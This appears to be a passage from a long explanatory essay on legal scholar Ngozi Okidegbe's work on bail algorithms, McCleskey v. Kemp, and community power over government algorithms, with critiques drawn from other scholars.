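The legal scholar Seema Saifee uses the trial as one of her opening examples in *Aggregation at the Bottom* (2026). She argues that the people most harmed by policing and prisons can collect many cases, look at them together, and find patterns that officials miss. Her summary of the trial includes the large declines among outreach referrals but omits that there was no detectable effect on the main measure. She also attributes the difference between the groups to the outreach workers' knowledge, an explanation more definite than the study's own.

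Saifee distinguishes her idea from the community knowledge that Okidegbe and others describe, which members of a community typically already have and pass on. Aggregating data can reveal something that even the people collecting it didn't know.

Okidegbe's example from bail court fits her subject better than the Chicago trial does. After a prosecutor promised to end cash bail, volunteers for a community bail fund watched more than a hundred hearings and recorded what the prosecutor requested and what the magistrate set. The magistrate set less than the prosecutor requested in 70 percent of the observed cases with cash bail, and never set more. These data describe the officials and can't raise any defendant's score, but they could help a bail reform commission decide whether its county needs an algorithm at all.

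## From public participation to political power: the work since 2022

Until 2022, Okidegbe wrote about algorithms mainly in criminal courts, especially bail hearings. Governments were also using them in schools and welfare offices, and in 2023 she began writing about public-sector algorithms in general. A local commission could in principle take charge of the one tool that a county's judges use for bail, but a commission for every algorithm in every department is harder to imagine. In her later work, she asks more often why some groups have so little power over the state to begin with.

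### "To Democratize Algorithms"

*To Democratize Algorithms*, published in the *UCLA Law Review* in September 2023, starts from a reform that already had broad political support. After a public outcry over government algorithms, many places began to let residents take part in how officials buy, build, use and oversee them. Okidegbe calls this the deliberative approach. It leaves officials with the final say, which she had criticized in bail reform.

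This remedy assumes that the problem is a lack of public deliberation, because agencies and courts often use algorithms that residents have never heard of. Okidegbe finds this diagnosis too narrow and writes that the problem is "not the mere absence of public input; it is one of power".

Okidegbe had argued that bail algorithms reduce people's political power, and she now extends that argument to government algorithms in general. She argues that they support state practices that keep oppressed groups poor and shut out of government, and that another public hearing won't change this. For example, a welfare office that wants to score benefit claims for likely fraud could publish a description of the tool, hold a hearing and accept written comments for 60 days. Even if every affected family spoke, the office would still make the decision. A wrong score could then stop a family's payments for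 a month, leaving the parents with less money and time to fight the next proposal.

This effect must vary in strength from tool to tool. A formula that stops a payment automatically presumably does more damage than a bail score that a judge can ignore.

She also warns, as she had about bail reform, that the deliberative approach can build trust in algorithms and so distract people from how the state's use of them deepens inequality. But a hearing also gives a tool's opponents a date, documents and an audience, so it could just as well help them challenge officials. Opponents of predictive policing have recently won in three cities where officials kept the final decision, which suggests that ordinary local politics can stop an algorithm. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recounts how the Los Angeles police gave up PredPol, a system for predicting where property crimes would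 happen, in spring 2020 after using it for a decade. That June, Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing, and in January 2021 Oakland's council voted unanimously to ban both predictive policing and biometric surveillance.

The Los Angeles case also supports Okidegbe's argument, because the police there acted after years of local resistance and national criticism. Protest may have mattered for the scholarship too. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) argues that the 2014 uprisings in Ferguson, Missouri, made possible the legal debate about race and algorithms in criminal law.

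Some advocates of participation already ask for more than a chance to be heard. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, defines public participation as influence over a system's design and deployment by the people most likely to be affected, "including decision-making power". Okidegbe's bail reform commission would easily meet that definition. In *Transparency's AI Problem*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba finds that open-government law falls short when agencies use algorithms, and she also wants direct participation and community control. The dispute is therefore partly about how much power officials will give up when they promise participation.

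In the article, Okidegbe aims to give oppressed groups the power to resist algorithms that reinforce their subordination. She treats this as a present task within a much longer project of equalizing power across society.

The commission had members and a vote, and it could design a tool as well as refuse one. By 2023 Okidegbe put more weight on refusal and on inequalities that no committee could fix. Her newer position avoids one weakness of the commission, since people don't need to master statistics, or defer to those who have, to oppose a tool. But it is less concrete, because a county could quickly appoint a commission, while officials told to "equalize power" would have little idea what to do. Blocking a bail algorithm also doesn't improve the five-minute hearings that continue without it.

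### *McCleskey v. Kemp* and the limits of accuracy

In *Beyond More Accurate Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the *Michigan Law Review*, Okidegbe explains that a constitutional challenge to a racially biased risk score would probably fail, mainly because of a 1987 death penalty case.

A Georgia court had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s, led by the law professor David Baldus. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, defendants received a death sentence in 11 percent of the cases with white victims and 1 percent of those with Black victims. After Baldus accounted for 39 nonracial factors, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high if the victim was white. McCleskey argued that this disparity violated the Fourteenth Amendment's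 Equal Protection Clause.

The Court rejected his claim five to four. It assumed that the statistics were sound, but held that they did not prove that anyone had discriminated on purpose in McCleskey's own case. To overturn the state's law itself, he had to show that Georgia had enacted or kept it because of its racial effect, not merely despite it. The state executed him in 1991.

Okidegbe argues that this rule protects algorithms especially well. Statistics are typically the only evidence that an algorithm discriminates. A county can also say that it adopted the tool to reduce racial inequality and that any disparity arose despite its intentions. Or it can attribute a high score to the defendant's risk factors, which is circular because the tool determines what counts as a risk factor.

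Okidegbe acknowledges an argument that *McCleskey* should not block these claims, since it concerned capital punishment, but she does not accept it. She cites Brenner et al. (2020), who also think the Court's decisions appear to rule out an equal protection challenge to risk assessment. *Beyond Intent*, a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes unintended harms from well-meaning people as "quite simply, nonactionable".

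Her essay reviews a version of *McCleskey* that the law professor Mario Barnes wrote for a 2022 book of rewritten Supreme Court opinions. In his version, the defendant wins. Under his test, a claimant must show that the state has a history of explicit racial discrimination and that valid statistics reveal a racial disparity today. The court then presumes purposeful discrimination, even if it is unconscious. The state can keep its system only by proving that the system serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way, a standard known as strict scrutiny.

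Suppose a tool labels 40 percent of a county's Black defendants high risk but only 20 percent of its white defendants, and many of the extra labels are false alarms. Under the real *McCleskey*, the county can defend itself by saying that it wanted fairer bail decisions. Under Barnes's version, a defendant would present the disparity along with the history of risk instruments, which, Okidegbe points out, openly used race to predict dangerousness for most of the twentieth century. The county would then have to justify the tool, and she thinks it would fail, because inflated predictions serve no compelling purpose. A court could order the county to stop using the tool, award damages or set aside a detention order that had depended on the score.

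Lawsuits like this would push counties toward more accurate tools, the goal of much research on algorithmic fairness. Okidegbe thinks accuracy is not enough. Poverty, pollution and unstable housing or work can raise a person's risk of violence, and they disproportionately affect Black communities, so even accurate forecasts would differ by race. She draws on the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's idea that an algorithm can "compound" an injustice by counting it against the person who suffered it.

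For example, a man loses his apartment because his landlord wants no Black tenants. His court notice goes to the old address, and he misses the hearing. The Public Safety Assessment counts the missed hearing, and its prediction that he is now more likely to miss another may be accurate. If a judge jails him because of the score, the landlord's discrimination harms him a second time, and a better statistical model would not prevent that.

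Okidegbe concedes that accurate predictions would free a significant number of Black people who are now in jail, which is a large benefit to weigh against a theoretical objection. Defenders of algorithms also argue that a formula's bias is easier to find and correct than a judge's. She replies that calling something an improvement over the status quo raises the question "for whom", and that Barnes's test would make both biased algorithms and biased judges unconstitutional. This is a good reason not to settle for the better of two bad systems. But someone must still decide whether to release each person, and her argument works better as a case for jailing far fewer people than as advice on how to make that decision.

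Okidegbe writes that Barnes's approach, taken to its natural conclusion, would invalidate most criminal statutes, if not all of them, and she accepts that consequence. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority in 1987, treated the threat to the whole criminal justice system as a reason to reject McCleskey's claim. Okidegbe sees it as evidence of how much needs to change, though she admits that the change "might be impossible". Courts seem much more likely to reason like Powell, so for now a defendant can't do much with her argument.

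### Assumptions about race

Jessica Eaglin, the legal scholar who had reviewed Okidegbe's article on bail commissions, doubts that improving or abolishing the algorithms would go deep enough. *Racializing Algorithms* (Eaglin, 2023) divides the legal debate into two camps. One treats mass incarceration as too many people in prison and asks how to adjust algorithms to help. The other sees a government that manages poor and Black people largely through criminal law, and many in this camp want to abolish the algorithms. Eaglin objects that both camps treat race as a settled fact that exists before the law acts on it. She thinks law helps to produce race by making a racial hierarchy look normal.

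Okidegbe identifies three assumptions. Reformers present the algorithm as inevitable, partly because they believe judges can never overcome their prejudices. This makes racism seem like a natural force that only a machine can control, although people created it and can change it. Reformers also assume that the tools do society little harm. And when scholars debate whether a formula may take race into account, they treat race as fixed, which makes racial inequality look natural too.

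A county that abolishes its bail algorithm could leave all of this in place. Its judges might go back to cash bail, and its officials might still believe that racial disparities in jail populations are inevitable.

Eaglin admits that her argument may disappoint readers who want a legal fix. This is a serious limitation, because abolishing a harmful tool could get people out of jail this year even if nobody changes their mind about race. Her criticism still applies to parts of Okidegbe's work, since a lawsuit under Barnes's test would compare racial groups without addressing how the law came to define them. Okidegbe says she is "very sympathetic" to the view that intent may be the wrong thing to look for, and calls Barnes's approach a useful but incomplete starting point.

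In two of her shorter pieces, Okidegbe tries to change how people think about the technology. "Of Afrofuturism, Of Algorithms", published in the journal *Critical Analysis of Law* in March 2022, connects algorithms with Afrofuturism, a tradition in art and thought that imagines Black futures, often through technology. In the *McCleskey* essay, she cites this article for the point that biased algorithms keep criminal punishment, and the poverty and ill health that follow, concentrated in poor Black communities. She later named Afrofuturism as one of the "liberatory imaginaries" that overlap with Black feminism.

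Okidegbe (2024), in *Revisioning Algorithms as a Black Feminist Project*, a chapter free to read online, proposes that Black feminist thought should guide how society governs algorithms. She takes four ideas from it:

- Oppression takes different forms for different groups.
- Resisting it means rejecting the ways of thinking that make it seem natural.
- All knowledge reflects the position of the people who produce it.
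- Black women, like other subjugated people, are credible witnesses to their own oppression.

Because no group can stand in for another, a single "community seat" is not enough on any advisory board. A woman who lost her children while in jail and a shop owner who has been robbed twice may live on the same street but want opposite things from a bail tool. Okidegbe also warns that diversity schemes tend to favor the most privileged members of an oppressed group.

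The third idea is hard to reconcile with her description of police and court data as "inaccurate", since she writes that objective knowledge does not exist. She could answer that comparing accounts from several positions reveals mistakes that would go unnoticed in a single account, which would fit her case for community knowledge sources. But that answer implies that some accounts are closer to the truth than others, so community accounts would have to be checked in the same way.

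She also writes that communities' resistance tactics are "powerless" against decisions based on an algorithm's prediction. The bans in Santa Cruz and Oakland show that this is too strong, at least as a claim about politics. Elsewhere in the chapter she is more moderate, calling reforms that make algorithms more transparent, participatory or accurate "worth pursuing" because they would reduce oppression at the margins.

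The chapter appears in *Feminist Cyberlaw*, edited by Meg Leta Jones and Amanda Levendowski. In *Breathing Feminism into the Machine*, Ari Waldman (2024) welcomed the book as a "call to action to build from critique to change". He suggested that readers could judge proposals by how they rebalance power, which is close to Okidegbe's own standard. Waldman is a friendly reviewer, and Okidegbe had guest-lectured in his seminar a few months earlier.

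### Beyond consultation

In her most recent major article, "How Not to Democratize Algorithms" (Wisconsin Law Review, 2025, issue 4), Okidegbe criticizes what she calls consultative algorithmic governance, in which officials ask communities, particularly marginalized ones, for their views on an algorithm. Examples include public hearings and standing advisory boards that help officials judge a tool's effects.

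Okidegbe objects to the assumption that communities should only advise, which in her view hides a political conflict. A new algorithm can be used to justify more harsh treatment of people whom the police already treat harshly, but officials who ask only for feedback treat it as a neutral project that needs some adjustment. Communities may want to influence how developers build a tool, change the policy around it, oversee it for years or gather enough political power to stop it. Okidegbe wants governments to provide resources for all these aims, so that communities can consult, collaborate or check institutional power.

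Suppose a sheriff plans to buy software that predicts where crimes will happen. A block association that wants to understand the software and comment on it may need only a clear briefing. A group of former prisoners that wants certain arrest records left out needs access to the data and a statistician's help. A third group that wants to stop the purchase needs organizers and perhaps a lawyer. A monthly advisory meeting would serve the block association fairly well but the other two groups badly.

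This position is more flexible than the one in "To Democratize Algorithms" because it accepts consultation as a legitimate aim for communities that want it, as long as officials don't stop them from seeking more. It is also more practical, because a budget can pay for a statistician. But the sheriff would be funding people who want to defeat his plan, so he would have an incentive to choose the friendliest groups. Some residents might also want the software because they are afraid of being shot. Okidegbe expects participation to be contentious, and resources could make the contest fairer. Someone would still have to decide who wins, and the bail reform commission was at least designed to do that.

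She has also supported changing how government agencies involve the public. In September 2025 she co-signed a Georgetown University concept paper by Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance*. The co-signers support its proposals overall, though not necessarily every idea. According to the paper, agencies usually ask for comments after drafting a rule, when comments are often too late to matter. Companies pay people to follow the process, while most residents have other demands on their time. Agencies often turn to civil society groups to speak for the public, but in technology policy many of those groups mainly pass on the opinions of credentialed experts.

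Cohen and colleagues want agencies to involve the public from the time they first decide what to work on through enforcement. They also want agencies to help people take part and to explain technical evidence well enough for outsiders to challenge it. These proposals are the best case against giving up on disclosure and hearings, because many of the failures have identifiable causes that an agency could fix.

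The concept paper lists greater legitimacy for agencies among the benefits of participation, whereas in 2023 Okidegbe called the legitimacy that deliberation gives algorithms a hidden cost. The two positions are compatible if legitimacy is a benefit only when the agency has earned it. An agency deserves more trust if it drops a tool after residents expose its faults, but not if it holds a hearing and carries on regardless. Cohen and colleagues also warn that reflexive distrust of experts would endanger the public, whereas Okidegbe claims that objective knowledge does not exist.

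People outside Okidegbe's circle are also interested in sharing power over AI. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, questions whether the usual top-down regulation suits a technology that will affect everyone.

Okidegbe's 2025 CV shows that she has spoken on the subject to judges as well as academics. In March 2025 she gave a lecture called "When 'Democratization' Isn't Enough" at a judicial education seminar. She presented "Participation, Algorithms and the Criminal Process" at Yale that April and at Harvard in May. Her unfinished papers include "Rethinking The Place of Communities in Algorithmic Governance" and "Democratic Contestation, Criminal Justice, and the Age of AI".

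She is also asking who makes the rules in evidence law, the field of her early article on rap lyrics. Her CV lists a forthcoming chapter called "Democratic Evidence" in *Critical Evidence*, a book edited by Capers, Harris and Simon-Kerr (2026). The book's advertised contents list what is presumably the same chapter as "Evidence Rulemaking and Community Participation", in a section on the people who write the rules. Cambridge University Press's *Evidence* catalogue gave October 2026 as the publication date. These listings do not describe the chapter's argument.
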